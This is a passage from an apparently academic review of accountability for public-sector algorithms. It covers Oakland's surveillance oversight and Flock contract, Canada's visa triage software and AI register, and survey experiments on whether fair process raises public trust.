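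It has been less successful with licence-plate readers, which photograph the plates of passing cars. In 2025 the police asked for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras were already in use across the city. According to Piedmont Exedra, the commission voted 4–2 against the contract in October because of privacy concerns, and the council's public safety committee split 2–2 in November. Opponents feared that federal immigration agents would obtain the data. Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that two commissioners resigned and one sued the police.

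In December the full council approved the contract by seven votes to one, as KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reports. Police leaders argued that cameras could fill gaps left by a shrinking force. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, among the supporters. The company had an interest in describing its support as broad, but residents did disagree. The ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's advice but allows the council to reject it.

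Eight months later, the city still had not signed the Flock contract. *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026), by the writer of the Oakland Observer, a newsletter on council meetings, reports that the police confirmed this. The writer does not know why, but guesses that the cameras are running under an older arrangement with the California Highway Patrol, which expires next year. The 40 or more extra cameras that the police had called necessary were not in place. A council vote permits officials to sign a contract but does not require them to, and no councillor seems to have told the public about the delay.

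Residents have learned more from the annual reports that the ordinance requires from the police. In 2025, the first full year of use, the cameras recorded licence plates about 638 million times, or roughly 1.7 million times a day. Dozens of other agencies, some outside California, could search the records after filling in a simple online form. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission was still at work in June 2026, when its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) included a revised policy on licence-plate readers and a report on police cameras that nobody had used in 2025.

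### What an outside body needs

The two cases suggest that external accountability depends on four things. The outside body needs information about a system before the decision and while the system is in use. The agency must be required to answer the outside body's objections with reasons. Someone outside the agency must have the power to block the system. The people who do the checking need staff and money, because reading technical reports and going to court take time.

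| What the outside body needs | Detroit | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A public report 14 days before the council's discussion, which the city published late for ShotSpotter | Reports before approval and every year, but a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents |
| A duty to answer | A public hearing before approval | Police must explain why alternatives are inadequate, and the council must make specific findings |
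| Power to block | The council can refuse new technology, but its 2020 vote could not end facial recognition | The council can refuse a system or end its use after a yearly review; the commission only advises |
| Staff and money | The police board has paid staff, but residents had to sue to enforce the ordinance | Nine volunteers with no full-time staff; residents who win in court recover their legal costs |

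Oakland does better on the first three. Its law also deals with the argument that Detroit used against its residents, by treating any violation as an injury and letting any person sue. Anyone the police unlawfully put under surveillance can claim at least $1,000. Detroit had an advantage only in staff. Hicks and White toured the police department's surveillance centre and consulted officials in other cities before writing their recommendations. Oakland's commissioners see a proposal much earlier, but have to study it in their spare time.

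Pandey and Saxena draw a similar list of conditions from Oakland. They want a legal power of refusal in place before any consultation begins, an independent oversight body, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly review. The list omits staff, although they blame a lack of staff for the commission's difficulties and recommend elsewhere that governments fund independent review. Staff should be included, because a right to demand documents is of little use to a volunteer who has no time to pursue them.

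Even with all four, an outside body may approve a bad system. The council makes the final decision in both cities, and a majority that trusts the police can make the required findings and approve the system. The ordinance requires the council to judge that benefits outweigh costs, and there is no obviously correct answer for a licence-plate reader that helps solve some murders but records everyone's journeys.

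### Do agencies record only the objections they can ignore?

Pandey and Saxena use the term "legibility trap" to explain why agencies keep consulting people without changing their plans. The term draws on the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify what they govern in order to administer it. An agency that must prove it consulted the public counts meetings, sorts comments into categories it set beforehand, and files reports. A worry about data security fits these categories, but a demand to abandon the project, or testimony about how the police have treated Black residents for decades, does not. The objections most likely to restrain the agency are therefore left out of its records, even if every official acts in good faith.

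They add that this process harms the people who testify, because someone who speaks at hearing after hearing and never gets a real answer may stop feeling that speaking is worth the effort. Their evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted". Years of campaigning could plausibly have this effect, but one person's remark isn't enough to establish how common it is or to distinguish it from the ordinary disappointment of losing.

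The evidence for the main thesis comes from 22 documents, eight about Allegheny County's screening tool, seven about Detroit and seven about Oakland. Both researchers coded every document for whose voice appears, what words describe the public's contribution, what words justify the decision, where in the document the public appears, and what is missing. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose not to calculate how often they had agreed. Close reading can reveal things a count would miss, such as a sentence in which only the county acts. But another reader might code the same sentence differently, and judging what is missing depends on knowing what people said elsewhere, so the researchers included one community document for each city or county. They chose the three cases for their differences, so the cases can illustrate a mechanism but can't show how often it occurs.

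For Detroit's 2020 vote, the paper relies on a public-radio news story rather than a transcript, and concludes that the council's deliberation did not engage with Petty's statement. But Michigan Public's story, which contains the same quotations from Petty and Tate, also reports that Councilmember Raquel Castaneda-Lopez voted no because of the technology's racial bias and its use in a mostly Black city. She called this "the crux of the issue". At least one councillor therefore did engage with Petty's point, although she was outvoted.

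Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single case in which a well-designed participatory process made a public AI system accountable to the community without any outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. Oakland is not such a case, because its commission is backed by law. This test applies to their claim that participation needs legal power to bind an agency. Their claim about records needs a different test, which is whether official documents contain demands to refuse or ban a system.

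Oakland's official records contain several counterexamples to Pandey and Saxena's claim that the inputs most able to constrain power are "systematically absent from every official record". The ban on facial recognition began as an item on an official agenda and became law. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020) lists the proposals for the two later bans. Pandey and Saxena's own 22 documents include the amended ordinance and commission records from 2020 and 2021. Amsterdam's research website, which is outside their sample, provides another counterexample because it recorded the Participation Council's advice to stop and its reasons.

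They acknowledge that Oakland partly escaped the trap, and reply that the trap there has shifted from whether officials acknowledge opposition to whether they obey the law. The withheld documents support that description. But if an agency is in the same trap whether it omits an objection, records and overrules it, or breaks a disclosure law, it is hard to imagine what a city outside the trap would look like.

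A narrower version of the thesis still holds. Agencies under no binding requirement tend to describe participation in terms of their own efforts, as Allegheny County's documents do, and recording an objection does not oblige anyone to act on it. In the case of the Flock vote, a resident pointed out on the City of Oakland's comment page that the commission had rejected the contract, and asked why councillors were ignoring the risks. Oakland had publicly documented demands not to deploy the system, as Pandey and Saxena recommend, but the council still approved the contract.

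## Canada's visa triage and AI register: what disclosure achieves

Oakland's police must publish a report before the city council votes on a new surveillance system. Canada's immigration department also publishes documents about the software that sorts visa applications, but no council has to approve the software first. The Canadian case shows what disclosure can do when it doesn't come with the power to block a system.

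### How the visa system sorts applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began piloting software in 2018 to sort visitor-visa applications from China. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the department wanted to manage a growing number of applications and improve its service. In January 2022 it extended the software to every visitor-visa application from outside Canada. IRCC (2022) reported that the software had by then helped officers with more than a million applications.

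An application now goes through four steps:

1. The software decides whether the application is routine. Someone whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years may count as routine.
2. If it is routine, the software finds the applicant eligible. It cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.
3. The software sorts all other applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who decide on eligibility themselves.
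4. An officer checks every applicant for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the software's finding.

Officers wrote some of the sorting rules, and machine learning produced others from past applications. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the model is a decision tree, a branching series of if-then questions. The National Research Council, a federal research body, suggested that IRCC also try more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

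IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool can estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. The department then checks whether its tools' results match those of a full human review. A model that copied officers' past prejudices would pass this check, which has the same weakness as testing the hospital score against spending.

### What applicants wanted to know

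In January 2022 IRCC published the research council's review of the model and its own answers to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a federal questionnaire about the risks of automated decisions. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review dates from 2018, before the federal directive on automated decisions, and does not cover everything in it.

Das and colleagues compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a long answer. IRCC rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It said it had processes for testing the data for bias, but much of the supporting material is not public.

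In September 2025, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the three groups about visitor visas, which made up about 5 percent of the posts. One poster's friend had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. An officer refused the application because the friend's finances were "insufficient", and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others asked whether a US visa would speed up processing, or compared their waits with the official estimate, which one of them had seen rise from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas did not know whether they should apply again before the birth.

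Das and colleagues conclude that IRCC has made the system understandable to auditors but not to applicants, and argue that the official assessment overlooks nationality and the burden of waiting. The posts support the conclusion about applicants, who were guessing at criteria missing from the published documents. But the posts don't show that the software caused the problems. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms, and people who got their visas quickly had less reason to post. Only officers refuse applications, so even a perfect explanation of the sorting would not have told the friend how much money to show.

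Applicants on these forums mostly advised each other. They recommended showing proof of property or an employer's letter granting leave, and avoiding any hint of wanting to stay in Canada. The study did not examine what professional advisers thought of the assessment. It mentions complaints from lawyers, but these concern Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that condenses applications so that officers can process them faster. The lawyers said that officers sometimes relied on the summaries and sent generic refusals. IRCC replies that Chinook makes no decisions and is not AI.

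### What the AI register contains

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across the federal public service. The minister responsible called it "an important step in building public trust" in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025). Canada discloses more than most countries. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), 58 percent of countries have some framework for AI transparency, but governments seldom apply the same standards to their own systems.

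Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed the whole register in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). The register lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees. Agencies were still developing 44 percent of them and had put 39 percent into use.

*Canada's proposed AI Register*, by the legal scholar Teresa Scassa, lists what each entry contains: an identifier, the system's name, the responsible department, a short description, who uses the system, who developed it and any vendor. Entries also cover the system's status, capabilities, data sources and expected results, as well as personal data and whether users are told about the system. Officials chose these fields after looking at other registers and at the data they already had, according to the Government of Canada's *National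 Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. They described the result as an early version for gathering feedback.

Das and colleagues found that entries describe the technology much more fully than the work around it. The border agency, for example, uses a name-matching tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data. The tool's entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the matches. Few entries explain how staff learn to use a system or what they should do when it makes a mistake.

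Chinook does not appear in the register under that name, so someone who had heard of it from a lawyer would not find it by searching there. IRCC has disclosed the tool elsewhere, in a briefing for a parliamentary committee.

The register has no field for who chose a system's purpose or what alternatives they rejected, so readers can't tell from it whether the responsible department chose the purpose or a vendor suggested it. The "expected results" field lists the benefits an agency hopes for, but not why the agency chose the system over hiring staff or simplifying a form.

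Other countries' registers have similar gaps. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared registers and inventories using 23 common fields. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals, and only the French and Dutch ones had a field for the legal basis. None of the common fields covers rejected alternatives, though the comparison left out fields specific to one source. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had filled in only 55 percent of the entries for each field.

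### The question about alternatives

Canada's impact assessment comes closer to explaining why an agency chose a system. The form's "Reasons for automation" section includes a question about whether the agency considered non-automated alternatives. Two completed forms show how agencies answer this question.

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers tools that approve the eligibility of routine applicants for work permits inside Canada. The tools use rules written by staff, not machine learning. IRCC said it had considered alternatives but did not name them. It said an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats had favoured automation because it would be faster and use resources better. It gave the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC".

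Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for unemployment benefits. The department recalculates a claim when it receives new information, and has a large backlog of these recalculations. The model predicts which ones would not change a person's benefit, so that staff can close them and concentrate on the rest. The department said it had considered alternatives, and explained why it preferred automation with a paragraph about reducing the backlog. It gave the same paragraph in answer to five other questions, including why the model would have little effect on people's rights.

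According to the form, electronic employment records had greatly increased the number of recalculations. An alternative to the model might have been to change how those records trigger a recalculation. That might not have worked, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone considered it. The department consulted no one outside the federal government. It reported "no trade-offs", although it acknowledged that the model could wrongly close a claim from someone entitled to more money.

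The explanation of why an agency preferred automation earns no points on either form, so a poor answer does not change the risk score.

### Three things an agency can disclose

An agency can disclose how a model works, how well the model performs, and why the agency chose the problem it addresses. Canada has published some information on all three, but the least on why it chose the problem.

| What an agency can disclose | Visa system | AI register |
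|---|---|---|
| How the model works | The type of model and the steps in the process, but not the rules | A short description, capabilities and data sources |
| How well it performs | Officers assess routine files 87 percent faster, but much of the material on bias testing is not public | Expected results, with no separate field for measured ones |
| Why the agency chose this problem | Growing numbers of applications and a wish for faster service | No field for who chose the purpose or what they rejected |

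The agency's reasons matter most for judging the framing, as an invented example shows. A visa office receives 600 routine applications a month, which take half an hour each, and 400 complex ones, which take two hours each. New software cuts the time for a routine application to ten minutes, which saves officers 200 hours a month. If the office spends those hours on complex applications, it can finish 100 more of them each month. If it cuts staff hours instead, people with complex applications wait as long as before.

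The office could use the same software to help people with complex applications or to save money. It could publish every rule and a flawless accuracy record without revealing which goal it had. An applicant who wants to dispute the goal needs to know what it was, who set it and what else they considered.

IRCC says that its tools let officers concentrate on complex cases, which suggests that officers spend the time saved on those cases. Das and colleagues argue in the visa study that the gains go mostly to people with routine applications. The 87 percent figure cannot show which account is right because it covers only routine files. To show who benefits, IRCC would need to publish waiting times for routine and complex applications before and after it introduced the software.

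### From transparency to trustworthiness

The usual case for disclosure has three premises:

1. People affected by a system, or others acting for them, can find the information that matters.
2. They can understand it.
3. They can act on it, by getting a decision corrected or the system changed or stopped.

If all three are true, an agency with a bad system will probably have to fix or abandon it, and people have some reason to rely on the systems that remain in use. This argument is about whether the systems deserve trust, and survey experiments would be needed to find out whether disclosure makes people trust them more.

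Canada's assessment and register are online, but IRCC keeps the sorting rules secret to prevent fraud. This concern is reasonable, because if everyone knew that a certain bank balance made an application routine, some people would borrow the money for a week. However, Das and colleagues point out that applicants who have to guess at the criteria may also misrepresent themselves. The fear of fraud also does not justify withholding the reasons for the system, since knowing why IRCC preferred software to more officers would not help anyone cheat on a visa application.

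Understanding the disclosures is less of an obstacle. The questionnaire is hard to read, and Scassa notes that the register's data files suit researchers better than the general public. But IRCC's web pages explain the process in plain language, including that the software never refuses an application.

Only the premise that people can act on the information clearly fails. Refused applicants can apply again or ask the Federal Court to review the decision, according to IRCC's work-permit assessment. These remedies are for individual decisions, and neither lets an applicant propose a different purpose for the system. According to the same form, a system with a moderate impact rating, like the visa system, needs a peer review and a public notice but no special approval to operate. IRCC consulted immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner's office, but this did not give them the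 power to refuse.

Parliament can question the department and change the law. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) is the committee briefing that mentions Chinook, and it dates from May of that year, about four months after the system's expansion. But most overseas applicants cannot vote in Canada, so even a good democratic process would give them little influence over how the department treats them. They depend on relatives, employers and campaigners in Canada to speak for them.

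### Do registers discipline agencies anyway?

A register might improve an agency's behaviour even if few citizens read it. To fill in an entry, officials have to find out which systems they use and what the risks are. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Esther Nieuwenhuizen found such a "disciplinary effect" in a 2025 study of Dutch registers. She called the registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" that leads agencies to take stock of their algorithms and check that they have safeguards.

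De Troya and colleagues examined one Dutch city's register with eight people: four municipal employees, two from an ombudsman's office and two from campaign groups. They focused on Avola, a tool that applies legal rules to help caseworkers decide who can receive welfare. According to the register, the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but the entry gave no findings. It left the ombudsman's staff and the campaigners with more new questions than answers.

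The city let the researchers read the rights assessment, which other people would have to file a freedom-of-information request to see. When asked how it measured errors, the city wrote that the errors were so marginal "that no number can be attached" to them. The requirement had made officials write an answer without making them count the errors. Still, the document gave the researchers something specific to criticise.

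In the workshops, municipal employees also explained who controlled Avola's purpose. They said the city's aldermen had commissioned the tool and decided whether to approve it. The outside participants could not have learned this from the register.

Registers can still help people who know what to look for. De Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers for ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, because these groups have the skills to use the information on other people's behalf. Researchers have already used Canada's register to show that Microsoft supplied 46 of the listed systems and that Chinook was missing.

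But a register puts little pressure on an agency over systems missing from the register. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, warned that Amsterdam's early register covered only the city's own systems and could draw attention away from those used by the police and courts. Das and Guha could match only nine of the 168 Dutch systems in a European database to entries in the national Dutch register, which had 1,507 entries. Some of the others may have appeared under different names.

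The discipline also depends on what officials have to write down. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check included an argument that the system was proportionate, so agencies can publish reasons as well as technical details. Canada plans to publish the second version of its register by the end of 2026. The government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises information about data, training, quality checks, accountability, measures of success, bias, privacy and security, but does not mention who chose a system's purpose or what alternatives they rejected.

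Scassa recommends linking each register entry to its impact assessment, which would at least lead readers to the question about alternatives. For the unemployment-benefits model, they would find the paragraph about the backlog, which doesn't really answer that question. Someone would still need the power to send the assessment back and ask for a real answer.

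## Survey experiments: does a better process raise trust?

The Canadian minister responsible for the AI register expected it to help build public trust. Researchers have tested expectations like this with survey experiments, which randomly give people different descriptions of a system and compare their answers. These experiments measure trust and perceived legitimacy, so they can show whether the public rewards an agency for a better process. That matters because an agency that gains nothing from a better process may adopt one only if the law requires it. The experiments can't establish whether a city had the right to build a fraud model.

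### Fair procedures or good results

Two lines of research lead to opposite predictions. According to *procedural justice* theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed, people will accept even a decision they dislike if the authority followed a fair procedure, for example by listening to different views. A claimant who loses a benefit after a proper hearing may therefore resent the decision less than one who learns of the loss from an unexplained letter. If the theory holds for algorithms, people should value transparency and involvement more than effectiveness.

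Research on democratic government suggests that people care mainly about results. Democratic Audit's *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018) describes an experiment in which people chose between commissions. They were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overran its budget by at most 10 percent than one that overran by 20 to 30 percent, and no other feature mattered as much. But they also valued democratic procedures independently of the outcome. The two predictions therefore differ over whether process or outcome matters more, so a researcher has to measure both on the same scale.

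### How much effectiveness is transparency worth?

König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, made this comparison in two German studies with more than 3,000 participants. They borrowed a method from market research, the choice experiment, because people are poor at reporting how much they value each feature of a product. Each participant made ten choices. Every time, they saw two versions of an algorithm and picked one of them or no algorithm at all. The versions differed in four ways:

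| Feature | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None; stakeholders give their opinions; stakeholders are asked for their consent |
| Transparency | Only the software company knows how the algorithm works; the organisation using it has a general understanding; independent experts test it thoroughly |
| Effectiveness | The algorithm predicts 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries |
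| Running cost | €6, €12 or €18 per household per year |

The first study covered only burglary prediction. The second, with 2,661 people, added an algorithm that predicts skin cancer. Half of its participants saw much higher success rates, between 85 and 95 percent, which are realistic for skin cancer but not for burglary.

König and colleagues gave each level of a feature a weight, treated an algorithm's value as the sum of its weights, and estimated the weights that best explained people's choices. The weights are useful mainly in comparison, because the ratio of two weights is the rate at which people trade one feature for another. In the first study, each additional burglary predicted per 100 added about 0.15 to an algorithm's value. Letting the police understand how the algorithm worked added about 0.68, as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries per 100. On average, then, people would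 give up that transparency for an algorithm that predicted five more burglaries per 100.

People disagree a lot, which the average doesn't show. Suppose two algorithms are identical except that one is transparent and predicts 5 burglaries in 100, while the other is opaque and predicts 15. Compared with the transparent one, the opaque one gains 1.5 for effectiveness and loses 0.68 for transparency, so its value is 0.82 higher. In this kind of model, the odds of choosing one option over another equal *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the difference in value, so the odds here are about 2.3 to 1 in favor of the opaque one. Of the people who chose one of the two algorithms, about 70 percent would pick the opaque one and about 30 percent would pick the transparent one, even though it predicts a third as many burglaries.

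In the second study, people valued transparency about as much as 4 extra points of effectiveness when success rates were low, and just over 6 when they were high. They valued stakeholder involvement less than transparency.

Whether stakeholders only gave their opinions or were asked for their consent made no detectable difference. Allegheny County's parents and Amsterdam's benefit recipients would have cared about the distinction, since being consulted did not let them stop anything. People also did not value testing by independent experts more than the police's own general understanding of the algorithm. An agency that only wanted to please the public could therefore ask for opinions instead of consent, and rely on its own general understanding instead of independent testing.

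König and colleagues conclude that the results fit the second prediction better, because people seem to care mainly about outcomes. There are two reasons to be careful about this conclusion. First, "effectiveness" meant only the share of burglaries or cancers that the algorithm caught. An algorithm that marked every street as high-risk would catch every burglary. Participants did not see how many quiet streets would get extra patrols, so they could not weigh the burden of false alarms on the people living there.

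Second, nobody in the experiment received an unwelcome decision, and procedural justice theory applies above all to people who have received one. König and colleagues acknowledge that people might demand more accountability if an algorithm had harmed them.

### When people have nothing to compare

After making their choices, the 2,661 participants in the second study said how far they supported using such algorithms at all. *Algorithms in the public sector* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) reports that support was only about 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people who had seen success rates of around 90 percent than among people who had seen rates of around 10 percent.

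The same people had given up transparency for an extra five or six points when they compared two algorithms side by side. But a gap of 80 points hardly affected their general support, because each person had seen only the high rates or only the low ones. Wenzelburger and colleagues think that most people don't know what counts as good performance. So people care mainly about results when they can compare them, which they can rarely do with a government algorithm outside an experiment.

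Other attitudes were more closely related to support. People who considered security or health most important scored about 0.2 higher than those who considered it least important. People who trusted the institutions in charge were also more supportive, and people who were uneasy about technology were much less supportive. These are correlations, since the researchers randomly assigned only the success rates. Trust in the police might lead people to accept police algorithms, or a general respect for authority might explain both.

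Participants who wanted more openness from government were less supportive of burglary prediction, but there was no such link for skin cancer screening. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people worry more about openness when the state can interfere with their liberty. If they are right, attitudes to medical screening would be a poor guide to what people want from a fraud model.

### When people hear about the risks

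Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK short descriptions to read, whereas a choice experiment reduces transparency to one line in a table. Each of the 1,198 people in their analysis read one description about tax administration, one about welfare claims and one about the risk assessments that courts use for bail. Each description was randomly chosen from five versions. Participants then said how much they trusted the government and whether they felt that citizens were losing control over its decisions.

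| What people read | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does routine work and brings benefits | 4.50 |
| The same benefits, but the government comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| The same benefits, but people may be unable to challenge decisions | 5.36 |
| The same benefits, but it is unclear how the AI reaches decisions | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but even this description made them feel less in control. When the description also mentioned a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials. Depending on the risk, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

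Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a sequence in which efficient AI wins support at first, governments use more of it, and the public then learns about its drawbacks and turns against it. Their experiment makes this sequence plausible but did not follow participants over time.

The results seem to contradict König and colleagues, whose German participants gave up transparency for a modest gain. But those participants had read about undetected bias once, in the introduction, and then compared figures in ten tables. The British participants had at least 30 seconds with each description and answered questions straight afterwards. The British descriptions also didn't say how large the benefits were, so nobody can calculate how much efficiency would have offset the risk. The German method may better predict how people react to a vendor's figures, and the British method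 how they react to news of a scandal.

The British study also tested warnings rather than safeguards. People lost trust when they read that they might be unable to challenge a decision. This suggests a working appeals process would help, but nobody in the study read about one. The questions about trust were very general. One was whether the government always acts in its citizens' best interests, and a person could doubt that and still be willing to use an automated tax service.

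### Disclosure, explanations and human involvement

A Finnish project tested safeguards more directly. *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference paper, describes an earlier experiment in which 932 civil servants judged automated assessments of what families need from child welfare services. According to the paper, the civil servants saw the process as considerably more legitimate when the agency disclosed its use of an algorithm, and when a human took part in the decision.

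Civil servants make such decisions but are rarely subject to them, so their approval is weak evidence of what families would think. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with a representative sample of Finns in spring 2024. They expected citizens to be more reluctant than civil servants to let an algorithm decide, and to value disclosure more.

The kind of disclosure may matter too. König and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, as evidence that people value an explanation of an algorithm's decision more than basic openness about the algorithm. So they were surprised that their participants gave no extra credit for testing by independent experts, which is arguably more rigorous than an explanation for laypeople. One possible reason is that an explanation is useful to the person who receives it. The people who asked on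 Reddit about refused Canadian visas wanted to know what officers expected. An audit might have protected applicants better, but it would not have told them that.

König and colleagues also mention studies in which openness reduced trust in government, perhaps because it made people suspicious. An agency that judged its register by its effect on public trust might therefore see honest disclosure as a mistake.

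### When people lose a decision

Tyler's theory is about people who don't get what they want. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied such people in *AI and Collective Decisions*. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent." The experiment had 181 online participants and covered three disputes about work: the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should prefer domestic workers to foreign ones.

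The researchers built a system with two parts. In the first, an AI interviewed people for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. In the second, a display charted how strongly a language model predicted each interviewee would support a proposal. Users voted on the proposal and then explored the chart. They had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could read and hear parts of the interviews. Finally, they saw the majority's decision and a short justification. The researchers randomly varied whether participants gave an interview and whether they used the display.

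All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display found the decisions more legitimate, trusted them more and understood other people's views better. They also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect. But the display did not consistently make them more curious about other people or more willing to engage with them, because it sometimes drew attention to how divided people were.

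This supports the view that people judge a decision by more than its outcome. The study is small, with about 45 people in each of the four groups, and none of the decisions changed anyone's wages. It also shows that perceived legitimacy can rise without any change in who has power, since users had already voted when they opened the display. An agency could use a similar display to help a community understand a real compromise, or to make people more comfortable with a decision it had already made without them.

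### Does it matter who chose the problem?

Most of these experiments keep the goal fixed and vary how the system works or how people learn about it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying the goal. Across two experiments, 1,193 participants read about algorithms that recommend job candidates for interviews or defendants for release on bail. Some read that the algorithm treated everyone equally, and others that it favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups. The rest read nothing about whom it favoured.

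People of all political views approved of equal treatment and condemned an algorithm that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated this as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the dominant racial group.

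The descriptions never named the marginalised groups, and Lima and colleagues found that participants thought of different groups, or of none. Some participants also read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust, but this did not change their opinions of the algorithms. An agency whose framing of a problem is disputed should therefore not expect to settle the dispute by explaining its reasons more fully.

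None of these experiments varies who set the problem. The German studies come closest because they include the option of asking stakeholders for their consent, but somebody else had already decided to predict burglaries. Participants could also simply object to the premise by rejecting both algorithms, but they couldn't choose another use for the money, such as better locks.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. All participants could read about the same welfare-fraud model, trained to predict repayment orders, with the same error rate. Random groups would read that the target was a software company's default setting, or that an official, an elected council after a hearing, or a panel of benefit recipients had chosen it. Half of each group would then read that the model had wrongly flagged them. If procedural justice theory applies to framing, trust should depend on who chose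 the target, especially among people the model had flagged. If people care only about results, the four groups should report similar levels of trust.

Pignataro (2026), in *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support*, registered a plan for an Italian experiment that has part of this design. It would survey about 12,000 people on an automated system for allocating vouchers. Some would read about the risk of unequal treatment, some about both the risk and the safeguards against it, and some about neither. The survey would then randomly grant or refuse each person a voucher in the scenario. Participants could give up tickets in a real cash lottery to get an explanation, an appeal or an independent audit.

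This design could correct two weaknesses of the earlier studies, because participants lose something in the scenario and have to pay for the safeguards they say they want. The registry entry lists no results, and the planned experiment does not vary who decided how to score applicants.

### What weak demand for a fair process means

Even if the German results hold generally and most people would accept an opaque algorithm in return for a few more burglaries predicted, it does not follow that independent testing and consultation are a waste of money.

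The researchers told participants in the choice experiment how effective each algorithm was. Outside the experiment, a figure like "15 burglaries in 100" comes from a police force or a company that wants to use or sell the system, and someone has to check it. Amsterdam and the journalists who investigated Smart Check still disagree about how well it worked, and it took outside researchers to find the flaw in the hospital risk score. Even people who care only about results therefore need the process to find out what the results are.

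People can also want a safeguard without wanting to use it themselves. Few airline passengers read maintenance records, but they expect somebody to inspect the aircraft. BritainThinks found a similar attitude in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, its research for the British government. Participants had little personal interest in information about government algorithms but thought all of it should be available to both the public and experts.

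Most survey respondents are also not the people who would be harmed by the system's errors. A burglary prediction system might slightly benefit a whole city but send most of the extra patrols to a few districts. A representative sample would include few residents of those districts, so their objections would have little effect on the average. Those residents still have a claim to be heard, even if most respondents are indifferent to consultation.

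A defender of the survey results could reply that democracy means respecting what people want, even if they want less participation than academics do. If most people don't care to help design algorithms, governments do have less reason to hold a public consultation on every routine system, and more reason to rely on elected councils and expert auditors. But the survey answers don't amount to authorisation, because participants chose between invented algorithms in a few seconds and nobody told them that their answers would bind a police force.

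König and colleagues similarly think that citizens are unlikely to act as a check on officials who care mostly about performance, which makes binding rules on transparency and accountability more important. Wenzelburger and colleagues also doubt that the public will put much pressure on governments to justify the value judgements in their algorithms.

### Raising trust in a bad system

Greater trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it, as O'Neill argues, though many researchers and agencies treat it as a benefit in itself. Most of these experiments don't test whether people can tell if a system deserves their trust. The British participants sensibly lost trust when they learned about real weaknesses, but the German participants gave as much credit for weak oversight as for strong.

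Unjustified trust does harm because people who trust a system stop checking it. In an invented example, a welfare office's model wrongly stops the payments of 100 people. Forty of them appeal and get their money back. The office then publishes a web page about its fair and responsible AI but doesn't change the model. The next year the model makes another 100 mistakes, but only 15 people appeal, because the others assume the decision must be right. The web page has raised trust, and as a result 25 more people than the year before lose money they were owed. The office may also take the fall in appeals as a sign that the model has improved.

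## Public input into the rules of AI assistants

A welfare office's model makes one kind of prediction, so a critic can ask who chose what it predicts. General-purpose assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT have no single task; the same model may draft a poem for one person and a benefits appeal for another. Much of the framing is therefore in a document the company uses in training, which describes how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec.

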